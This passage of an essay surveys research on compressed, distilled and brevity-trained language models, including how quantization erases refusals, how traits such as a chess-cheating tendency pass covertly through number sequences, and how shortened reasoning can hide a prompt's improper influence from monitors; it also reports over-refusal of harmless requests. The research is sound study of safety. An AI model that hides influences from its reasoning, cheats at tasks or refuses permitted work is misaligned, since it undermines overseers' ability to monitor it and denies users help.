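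Some of the losses also appear in models that developers trained at different sizes. Jin and colleagues compared models from the OPT family, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions asked without an accompanying passage. With a passage, even the model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest one. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness on unfamiliar topics in smaller, uncompressed models. The loss of rare facts therefore probably results from small size and not just from compression.

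For reasoning, training seems to matter more than size. Before compression, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 76% of the competition problems in MATH-500, while the slightly larger LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 30%. That difference is much larger than the loss quantization caused in either model. Poor reasoning in a pruned model therefore does not show that competition on computing cost would make small minds reason poorly, because customers will pay for reasoning and developers can train a small model for it from the start.

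Experiments on damage may be a better guide to ems, because nobody could train a small em from scratch and engineers would have to remove parts of a finished mind. Brains differ from language models, and the similarity to semantic dementia concerns only the order in which knowledge disappears. But if the similarity holds more widely, a trimmed em would lose its less familiar knowledge long before its common knowledge, and might not notice what was missing.

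## Experiments on values, safety behaviour and personality in smaller models

Compressing a model can also change its dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth or keeping to a role. Ability scores predict these changes poorly, so researchers have to test for them separately. Most of their experiments study quantization and pruning rather than distillation.

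### Understanding people and playing a role

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten tests to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and to more than 35 compressed versions of them. They quantized the weights to 4 bits in three ways and pruned half of the weights in two ways. For pruning, they used SparseGPT, which could either remove weights anywhere (free pruning) or had to remove two of every four neighbouring weights (2:4 pruning). Some chips can use the regular 2:4 pattern to run faster.

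One of the tests, ToMBench, asks what the characters in short stories believe, want and mean. The table shows average retention in percent.

| Ability | Quantized (range of three methods) | Free pruning | 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where someone wrongly thinks an object is | 96–99 | 77 | 61 |
| Knowing what one person thinks another believes | 96–98 | 72 | 61 |
| Explaining an intention | 97–99 | 84 | 65 |
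| Recognising irony and sarcasm | 98–102 | 86 | 62 |
| Recognising a faux pas | 97–99 | 91 | 85 |
| Recognising a white lie | 102–108 | 99 | 94 |

Quantization did little harm, while pruning mainly damaged performance on questions about hidden beliefs and implied meanings. The true losses are probably larger than the scores show, because ToMBench is a multiple-choice test and models can guess some answers correctly. On questions about intentions, 2:4 pruning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 69% to 33%, so the model appeared to keep 47% of its original score. If every question had four options, it would have kept only 17% of its score above guessing. Some of this loss may just be the decline in reasoning that other studies found, since working out what one person thinks another believes takes several steps.

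In another test, the models played fictional characters in 1,785 conversations, which a separate model then scored. The pruned versions kept 88% of their score for getting facts about the character right, but only 77% for staying consistent from one turn to the next, 75% for behaving as the character would and 74% for varied expression. Ning and colleagues concluded that compressed models play a character more blandly before they lose the character entirely. However, the pruned versions also kept only 81% of their score for fluency, so much of the blandness may just be worse writing. Quantization usually had little effect on role-play. In one exception, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B lost about a quarter of its score for varied expression, while its score for sounding human rose.

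### When surface behaviour lasts longest

Ning and colleagues use the term "shallow retention" for their main finding, that a model's overall scores can remain acceptable after the abilities that support them have weakened. The clearest case is a test that asks how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. After 2:4 pruning, DeepSeek-V2-Lite still gave about 146 answers in the required format, down from 170, but its score fell from 62 to −21, which is worse than the zero that random answers would have scored.

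Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. After free pruning, Llama-3.1-70B picked the true answer from a list 42% of the time, down from 50%. But its written answers became more similar to the test's reference answers. A buyer who judged the model by those answers could conclude that it had become more truthful.

Other evidence for shallow retention is weaker. Compressed models obeyed single instructions better than they obeyed every instruction in a prompt, which Ning and colleagues took as a loss of overall coordination. But this gap would appear even if the models had lost no separate ability to coordinate instructions. If a model's chance of obeying each of two independent instructions falls from 80% to 60%, its chance of obeying both falls from 64% to 36%. The model then keeps 75% of its original success rate on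 one instruction and 56% on both.

Shallow retention is common, but a model can also lose correct formatting before it loses the ability to solve a problem. When Ning and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B with the GPTQ method, the share of school mathematics problems with a correct number somewhere in the answer fell only from 76% to 72%, while the share with that number in the expected place fell from 34% to 17%. Wang and Bagci's damaged models made similar formatting errors.

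### What a personality questionnaire can show

Ning and colleagues also gave the models 13 psychological questionnaires, and some scores were much higher in 4-bit versions than in the originals. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 7.4 for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people, compared with 2.0 for the original, and 7.5 for psychopathy, compared with 2.8. A 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 6.2 for treating money as a motivator, compared with 3.0 for the original.

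Compression may not have removed the Llama model's scruples, since more damage would presumably have removed more of them. After free pruning of half its weights, the model scored only 2.8 for Machiavellianism and 3.5 for psychopathy. A different 4-bit version scored 4.5 for Machiavellianism, with a spread of plus or minus 2.8.

The uncompressed models' answers weren't stable either. Ning and colleagues used one questionnaire to sort each model into a personality type 20 times. Five of the six models got one type ten times and another type ten times. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two types were ESTP and INFJ, which are opposites on all four letters. Only Llama-3.1-70B got the same type every time. One of its 4-bit versions also got that type all 20 times, although its extraversion score dropped from 94.5% to 54.5%, just above the point where the letter would change.

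Even a stable score would be weak evidence of a motive. A motive affects what an agent does in many situations, including some where acting on it has drawbacks. A questionnaire measures only which number the model writes after a sentence such as "I tend to manipulate others". Human answers are useful because psychologists have compared them with how people behave, but the same connection may not hold for a language model. A behavioural test of honesty would give the model something to gain by lying and compare how often it lied before and after compression.

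### Refusals after quantization

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the text stayed about as similar to reference answers as before, or became more similar, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points.

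These losses vary widely between versions with the same number of bits. According to an AI judge, 4-bit versions in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers, changed a model's refusal rate by at most 3 points. The 4-bit versions made with GPTQ changed it by up to 51 points, and those made with AWQ, another common method, by up to 57. The measured loss also depends on how one counts refusals. For one version of Mistral-7B, the judge's count differed by 65 points from a search for typical refusal phrases. But when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a large sample of the answers, none of the ten cases changed category.

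In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized only the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results, and left the weights unchanged. They tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters and counted how many requests each model refused before quantization but complied with afterwards.

When quantized to 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15% of the requests it had previously refused, although it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1 predicted text much worse but complied with only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused. In Qwen-2.5-7B, text prediction and refusal both collapsed at 6 bits. Gemma-2-9B complied with less than 1% of such requests at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits. A developer who found 4 bits safe for one model would therefore learn little about whether it is safe for another.

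A model that starts complying with harmful requests can also start refusing harmless ones. When quantized to 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B could no longer distinguish between the two. It complied with 55% of the harmful requests it had refused before, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2% to 85%.

Xu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the size of the rounding steps. As with weights, one extreme value in the cache can make the step too large for the rest. Suppose the numbers in one part of the cache vary over a range of 100, while those that help trigger a refusal vary over a range of 4. At 4 bits, 15 equal steps cover the whole range, so each is 6.7 wide. The refusal signal then fits inside a single step, and rounding can erase it. If the signal had its own steps, each would be 0.27 wide and the signal would survive. The average error hardly reveals the problem, because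 the signal is such a small part of the cache. In some models, however, the refusal signal lies in the parts with the widest range or is spread over many layers, and smaller steps alone do not preserve it.

### Whether safety falls faster than ability

Von Rad and colleagues measured abilities and dispositions in the same 17 compressed models, so the two can be compared directly. Their safety score combines resistance to manipulation, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows retention in percent for six of the models.

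| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, half pruned (Wanda) | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 | 85 | 95 |
| LLaMA, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 100 | 81 | 93 | 84 | 77 | 92 |
| LLaMA, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95 | 61 | 54 | 84 | 75 | 70 |
| Qwen, half pruned (Wanda) | 90 | 79 | 94 | 77 | 58 | 108 |
| Qwen, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99 | 99 | 94 | 87 | 72 | 94 |
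| Qwen, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 92 | 57 | 96 | 72 | 124 | 95 |

Safety fell further than knowledge, which developers usually check, in ten of the 17 versions. It fell further than reasoning in only four, all made from the Qwen model.

Damage can also keep a model's safety score high, perhaps partly because a badly damaged model cannot give a criminal useful help. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, the LLaMA model solved only 4% of school mathematics problems but kept 96% of its safety score. The Qwen model kept 89% of its safety score after the same pruning, compared with 77% after free pruning, which damaged its abilities less.

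Truthfulness followed ability much more closely. Its rank correlation with retained performance was statistically significant, as were those for ethics and robustness to disturbed inputs, all between 0.73 and 0.90. A model cannot reliably give true answers without the relevant knowledge. The correlations for fairness and privacy, 0.36 and 0.33, were not statistically significant. The effect on fairness, which covers stereotypes and disparagement, also varied widely between models. After AWQ quantization, the LLaMA model had 68% of its original fairness score and the Qwen model had 103%.

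Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, did not reveal these losses. Kadadekar found almost no relationship between changes in calibration and changes in refusals. Studies also disagree about whether quantization weakens refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened them, and in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Results vary so much between models and methods that a small study could find that quantization weakens refusals or that it does not.

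### What a distilled student inherits

The two distilled models in the table kept over 90% of their knowledge but lost other qualities unpredictably. The LLaMA student kept barely half of its teacher's truthfulness score. The Qwen student lost more safety than any other version but scored higher than its teacher on fairness. Distillation both shrinks and retrains a model, so these figures cannot show which caused a change. Ning and colleagues left distillation out of their study for a similar reason.

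The training material is a likely cause. If it contains no requests for help with a crime, the teacher never refuses one, and the student's training data includes no refusals to copy. A developer who wants a cheap model for summarising contracts, for example, could train it entirely on a teacher's summaries. The student would then pick up the teacher's other tendencies only if the summaries contained traces of them.

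In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through strings of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, which is a copy of the original model without the cat instruction, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before training.

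Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The numbers it writes depend on the sum of the two weights, while its liking for cats depends only on the first. Training the teacher to love cats raises its first weight to 2, which also raises the sum to 2. A student that starts from the same weights and learns only to match the sum will raise both weights equally, to 1 each. Its liking for cats rises to 1, half the teacher's level, although nothing in its training mentioned cats. In a different model, the liking for cats might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, so the same training would not change that liking.

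Real models mostly fit this account. In the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none in 1,000 answers before training.

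A shared start is not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in only one respect at a time. They trained thousands of students on number sequences under various settings. The table covers the Pythia models, most of which have 160 million parameters. It shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, and the typical rise among those students.

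| Teacher and student | Students with clear transfer | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |

The last row is the most relevant to competition on cost, because a cheap student is usually smaller than its teacher. Such a student seems unlikely to pick up many of its teacher's habits, good or bad, unless they appear in its training material, although one student in this group gained 45 points.

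The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained a whole model, so the adapter isn't always necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that a preference could nearly disappear when the student's standing instructions changed. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

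The numbers may also be more related to the trait than they look. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. A filter that searches for words about animals would not detect a signal in number frequencies.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student through number sequences. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. In another, the researchers adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it tried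 to cheat in every game of chess against a computer, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat. This is better evidence of a changed disposition than a questionnaire, because the researchers counted what the models did.

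A student can also pick up abilities from its teacher's answers to unrelated requests. One student trained on 11,000 of its teacher's replies to everyday requests, none of them about spelling, and its score at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. The teacher scored 95%. In all of these experiments, the student started as a copy of the model behind the teacher and always acquired a weaker version of the trait. A developer who distils a model into a copy of itself, for example to make it faster, should therefore expect some of its dispositions to carry over. But the losses in von Rad and colleagues' students show that developers can't rely on this to preserve the useful ones.

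### Why a disposition disappears

A model might lose a disposition because the disposition was expensive to run, because training had instilled it only shallowly, or because nobody measured it when choosing what to keep. The first explanation, which would worry anyone who hopes that safe models can compete on price, has the least support. Storing values takes little memory, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces. Xu and colleagues also recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision or using finer rounding steps. These repairs slowed the model by less than 1% and typically used no more than 7% extra memory.

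The main drawback of safety training for customers is that it makes models less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training and found that, on requests that only sound harmful, most of the loss came from unnecessary refusals. Buyers might avoid a model for this reason, but rounding a model's weights does not select against refusals in this way.

There is better evidence that safety training is shallow. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training. The model refused more sensitive questions at each stage, but its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall. Safety training seems to have taught the model to withhold its knowledge without removing it. If refusal depends on a small part of the model's activity, a small disturbance can disable it, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that random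 noise in the weights or a hardware fault may be enough. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that models had been trained to forget.

Quantization may stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing the pattern of internal activity that separates them from harmless ones. Kadadekar found this pattern almost unchanged in every quantized model tested, including those that had stopped refusing. This would make sense if the original model had refused by a narrow margin, since Wang and Bagci found that abilities with narrow margins fail first. But shallow learning of refusal can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1 kept nearly all its refusals even as it got worse at predicting text.

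Such losses reach customers because developers do not measure them. Most quantization methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original, so they treat an error that turns a refusal into compliance the same as an equally large error that replaces one synonym with another. The usual tests of knowledge do not catch lost refusals either. The price of testing was not the obstacle, since Xu and colleagues needed only 20 harmful prompts to work out which kind of repair a model required.

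The second and third explanations work together, because shallow training makes refusals easy to lose and narrow tests fail to detect the loss. Neither explains well why pruned models became worse at understanding beliefs and irony. Pruning damaged this ability along with reasoning, and a developer could not restore it by adjusting a few layers. A distilled student model may lack a disposition because it never learned it, in which case the remedy is to include examples of that disposition in the training material.

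## Experiments on faster answers and shorter reasoning

A mind's owner can make it faster without making it smaller, either by running it on more hardware or by training it to think for less time before it answers. Extra hardware changes only the cost of each thought, but the training may remove habits such as checking its own work.

### What speed costs

Hanson expected an em's hardware cost to rise in proportion to its speed, so speed would hardly affect its cost per task. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why this proportion fails at very low speeds. An em at half speed needs about half the processing power but just as much memory to hold the contents of its brain. If the processors cost $1 an hour at human speed and the memory costs a hundredth of a cent, the two cost the same at a ten-thousandth of human speed, and halving the speed again saves only a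 quarter of the total. Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed.

Working ems would run much faster than that, at speeds that depend on the job. Hanson expected managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast em can coordinate more tasks. Ems at a thousand times human speed would have to stay within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet without noticeable delays, so they would need to live in crowded cities.

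Speed does raise a language model's cost per task, because many users share each reading of the weights. In the earlier example, the model has 8 billion parameters and runs on a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second and rents for $2 an hour. For every token, the chip must read 16 gigabytes of weights, plus about 1 gigabyte of cache for each conversation of 8,000 tokens.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from the chip | Rent per million tokens |
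|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | $9.47 |
| 4 | 50 | 198 | $2.81 |
| 16 | 30 | 488 | $1.14 |
| 64 | 12 | 769 | $0.72 |

Serving 16 users instead of 64 makes each answer 2.5 times as fast and raises the cost per token by about 60%. Going from 16 users to one only doubles the speed again and makes each token cost eight times as much. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that processing requests in larger groups can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waits longer for the next token.

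An operator can also split a model across several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and beyond some number of chips these exchanges add more time than the split saves. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with four times as many parameters is at best about half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A buyer who needs fast answers therefore has a reason to prefer a small model, even if price doesn't matter.

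Demand for faster answers also favours models with fewer layers. In Erdil's formula, the shortest possible time is proportional to the number of layers but only to the two-thirds power of their width. Removing half the layers therefore halves the time, whereas removing as many parameters by narrowing the layers reduces it by only about a fifth. Models with fewer layers may reason less well, however, since von Rad and colleagues' student model with fewer layers lost more reasoning ability than their student model with narrower layers.

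Sellers now offer the same model at several speeds. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.1 Sol极速版快8倍，但依然口碑秒崩？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI charges twice the standard price per token for GPT-6.1 Sol at double speed, and six times the standard price at up to eight times the speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists two slower services at half the standard price. These prices include a profit, so they are only a rough guide to what speed costs OpenAI.

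The fast services weaken one reason for choosing a small model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) notes that real-time speed used to require a smaller or more specialised model. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed, for uses such as voice calls and diagnosing an ongoing system failure.

### How a small model speeds up a large one

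A chip takes so long to read a model's weights that processing several tokens in one pass takes almost no longer than processing one. A model writing an answer can't normally benefit from this, because each token depends on the one before. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens so that the larger model can process them in one pass.

The small model drafts, say, four tokens one after another. The large model then processes all four in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given each one. The program accepts or rejects the drafted tokens from left to right. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with a newly drawn one and discards the rest of the draft, and the small model starts drafting again from there.

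The rule for accepting tokens preserves the large model's probabilities. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gives it q, the program always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p / q. It replaces a rejected token only with one to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, chosen in proportion to the difference. The sentence "The cat slept on the" can serve as an example again, with the earlier teacher as the large model and the untrained student as the small one.

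| Next word | Small model drafts it | Program accepts the draft | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| bed | 25% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| roof | 25% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The totals are exactly the large model's own probabilities. The small model suggests "roof" too often, and the program turns the surplus into "sofa".

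In this example, the program accepts 80% of the drafts. If that rate holds for every token, each round yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.95 tokens. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes as long as 1.4 passes, and the text appears 2.1 times as fast. With an acceptance rate of 50%, it appears only 1.3 times as fast. Routine text therefore benefits more than surprising text, because the program accepts more of its drafts.

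Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. He estimated that, at a rate of 80%, drafting with an 8-billion-parameter model raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. Rejected drafts waste some arithmetic, but this matters little when the small model is much cheaper to run.

Speculative decoding saves time without removing any ability or disposition, because the answers follow the same probabilities as before. It also creates a role for small models that depends on large ones. A drafting model works well if it predicts what the large model would write, whether or not that text is correct.

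### Training a model to reason briefly

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens of working, before they answer. To shorten it, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts with the highest reward more likely. The simplest reward for brevity is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

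where λ is the penalty per token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a penalty of 0.005. On school mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures the average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because the saved tokens were worth more than the lost answers. Harder problems suffered more. The model kept 86% of its score on the easiest of the four test sets, but only 53% on the hardest.

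That model had little reasoning to cut, but models that write thousands of tokens per problem can often use half as many without losing accuracy. The table, from *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), shows accuracy and average tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained in different ways. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three sets for this model.

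| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4%, 4,777 | 26.7%, 12,571 | 23.3%, 12,247 |
| No length penalty | 85.7%, 2,594 | 32.5%, 8,027 | 24.4%, 7,602 |
| Fixed penalty per step | 83.7%, 1,276 | 25.2%, 3,264 | 20.6%, 2,702 |
| Adaptive penalty | 86.5%, 1,597 | 34.0%, 4,915 | 23.3%, 4,627 |

The adaptive penalty cut token use by almost 40% on each set compared with training without a length penalty, with no clear loss of accuracy. The fixed penalty cut more, but lowered the score by 2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024. A comparison with the untrained model would hide most of this loss, because the training also helped the model solve more problems.

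In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a model's own attempts at each problem to decide whether to encourage it to write more or less. They sampled 16 attempts per problem and compared the eight shorter ones with the eight longer ones. The reward included a penalty for length if the shorter attempts were right more often, a bonus if the longer ones were, and neither if there was no difference. Across four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B then used 38% fewer tokens than before, and its average accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.4%.

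Most of that saving came from ordinary training. A version that He and colleagues rewarded only for right answers already used 30% fewer tokens and scored 54.8%. Both versions trained with a limit of 6,144 tokens per attempt, which by itself encourages shorter answers. In the tests, the limit was 16,384 tokens, and the original model averaged almost 14,000 on the hardest set, so it probably hit the limit on many problems. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come simply from the trained models finishing more of their answers.

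A single limit for all problems also fits badly. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. One common limit gave no useful training signal on about half of the problems, and setting a separate limit for each problem reduced that share to about 1%. In training, however, a simple penalty did better than every version with separate limits, though it saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.3%.

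### Whether hard problems need the extra tokens

How hard a problem is depends on the model. He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from three Qwen3 models and sorted the problems by how often the model solved them. Answer length had little effect on accuracy for problems that a model solved more than three quarters of the time or less than a quarter of the time. For the problems in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers.

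Less reasoning can even help on fairly hard problems. When He and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model with a simple length penalty, it became more accurate on many of the problems it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. They suggest that the model had often been reasoning correctly before further reasoning led it to a wrong answer.

*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer answers to the same problem were less often right. This does not necessarily mean that long reasoning causes errors, because an attempt that begins badly also tends to run long. In most of the wrong answers, the first fifth of the text had already lowered the chance of success substantially, and the model rarely recovered. Cutting such an attempt short saves tokens but does not correct the answer, so a model that could recognise a bad start would do better to begin again.

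A lot of reasoning clearly helps with some work. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests agents on simulated scientific discovery, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 hard tasks at its default effort and 57 at its maximum. The maximum setting also allowed 24 times as many tokens per call, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the effort setting itself.

More problems are easy for a more capable model, so it can answer them with less reasoning. OpenAI reports in its guide to GPT-6 Astra that the model used substantially fewer output tokens than earlier models in several evaluations, and that its estimated cost per task was lower even though each token costs more. Pressure to shorten reasoning can therefore favour a larger model over a smaller one that has to reason for longer.

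### Which habits disappear first

Long reasoning adds three main behaviors: exploring alternative approaches, going back to correct earlier steps, and checking results. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) counted words associated with each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training in long reasoning rarely used these words, while a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used them often. When the researchers used the small model to guide the large one's word choices, the large one also began to explore, backtrack and check. If a large model loses these behaviors, a developer may therefore be able to restore them with a small model, without retraining.

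A length penalty should first remove the text that adds the least reward per token, which is most likely repetition. *ARBOR* (2026) traced where long chains of thought go wrong and found that repeating a check changed its result in less than 5% of cases. When a model derived something a second time, its later steps rarely used the second derivation. Switching approaches used many more tokens because the model searched in between, but it typically still reached the answer.

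Models sometimes find a complete, correct solution and then try another, which can lead them to a wrong answer. Most runs in which this happened still succeeded, but between a sixth and a third of the failed runs in *ARBOR* had contained a correct solution. Models that had learned when to stop would have used fewer tokens and kept those correct solutions.

The value of backtracking depends on the task. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on counterfactual arithmetic, where the usual rules don't apply. By default, the models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic, so a uniform penalty would discourage backtracking even where they needed more of it.

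These studies examined existing reasoning and did not count each habit before and after training for brevity. The order in which such training removes habits (repetition first, then redundant checks, and useful exploration later) is therefore inferred from what each habit contributes. A crude length penalty may not follow that order. He et al. found that Qwen3-4B improved at first under a simple penalty but then began to write longer answers again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. They suspect that the training had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

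Reasoning can also disappear without any penalty on its length. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for making a reference answer more probable. When a program could verify the answers, the reasoning became shorter at first and then recovered, but when nothing could verify them, it shrank to about ten tokens and stayed there. Forcing the models to write more made their performance worse. The reasoning seems to have disappeared in that setting because it did not improve the score.

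### Whether short reasoning still explains the answer

People also use a model's chain of thought to find out why it gave its answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it matches how the model actually decides. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking other models to predict what the first model would answer in a similar case, with and without seeing its reasoning. If the reasoning raises their accuracy from 60% to 72%, they gain 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives a score of 30%.

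Researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: cutting off every attempt at a fixed length, stating a target length in the prompt, or rewarding correct attempts for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases. Training with target lengths shortened the Olmo model's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38% to 21%. But rewarding relatively short correct attempts cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%.

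Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. Before training, the Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and its reasoning cited glucose. After training with one of the target lengths, it predicted diabetes in 91% of answers for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but no longer predicted its answers well.

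A separate test measured whether a reader of the reasoning could tell that something improper had influenced the answer. Flattery remained visible, as even very short chains of thought mentioned the user's political views before agreeing with them. In medical questions, the prompt sometimes included a hint that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. Most of the trained models revealed this influence nearly as well as before, but it became much harder to detect in all three models trained with the shortest target length. When Qwen3-8B's answer agreed with the hint, its reasoning appeared to ignore the hint 40% of the time, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues but presented their opinion as confirming its own diagnosis.

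How much a model's reasoning revealed depended on how far it had shrunk from the model's usual length. One model wrote longer chains of thought than another but revealed much less, because its training had shortened them more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that a length penalty had no consistent effect on what a monitor could detect, while another found that it hid some reasoning in toy tasks.

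Shorter text is not necessarily harder to follow. In a user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants struggled with long chains of thought full of branches and self-corrections, and asked for more concise ones with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. They also complained about repetition and abrupt jumps. A penalty on the number of tokens discourages repetition, but it does not reward keeping the sentences that connect one step to the next.

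### When deliberation pays for itself

Longer reasoning, like a larger model, is worth paying for if each additional success costs less than a failure would. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the adaptive penalty wrote 1,651 more tokens per problem than the one with the fixed penalty and solved 8.8 percentage points more. Each additional solution therefore took about 19,000 tokens, or 2 cents at $1 per million tokens. Removing the adaptive penalty made the reasoning longer, but each additional solution on AIME 2025 took about 270,000 tokens, or 27 cents, and the model solved no more problems on the other two sets in the table.

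Waiting can cost far more than the tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the 1,651 extra tokens take 28 seconds. If someone paid $30 an hour has to wait for them, each additional solution costs about $2.60 in wages. If the operator runs the model eight times as fast for six times the price, wages and tokens together come to 44 cents per additional solution. Fast hardware therefore reduces the pressure to cut reasoning, because the model can think for longer before its user loses patience. That pressure is greatest when a person is waiting for a slow model and weakest when the work runs overnight.

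A developer who trains a model with a length penalty sets the value of a right answer, perhaps without noticing. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.005 per token, a right answer is worth 200 tokens, or a fiftieth of a cent at $1 per million tokens. A buyer who loses $1 from a wrong answer would want a penalty 5,000 times smaller. If the developer chooses the penalty using simple questions where mistakes cost little, then sells the model for difficult questions where they cost a lot, the model will reason too briefly for its buyers.

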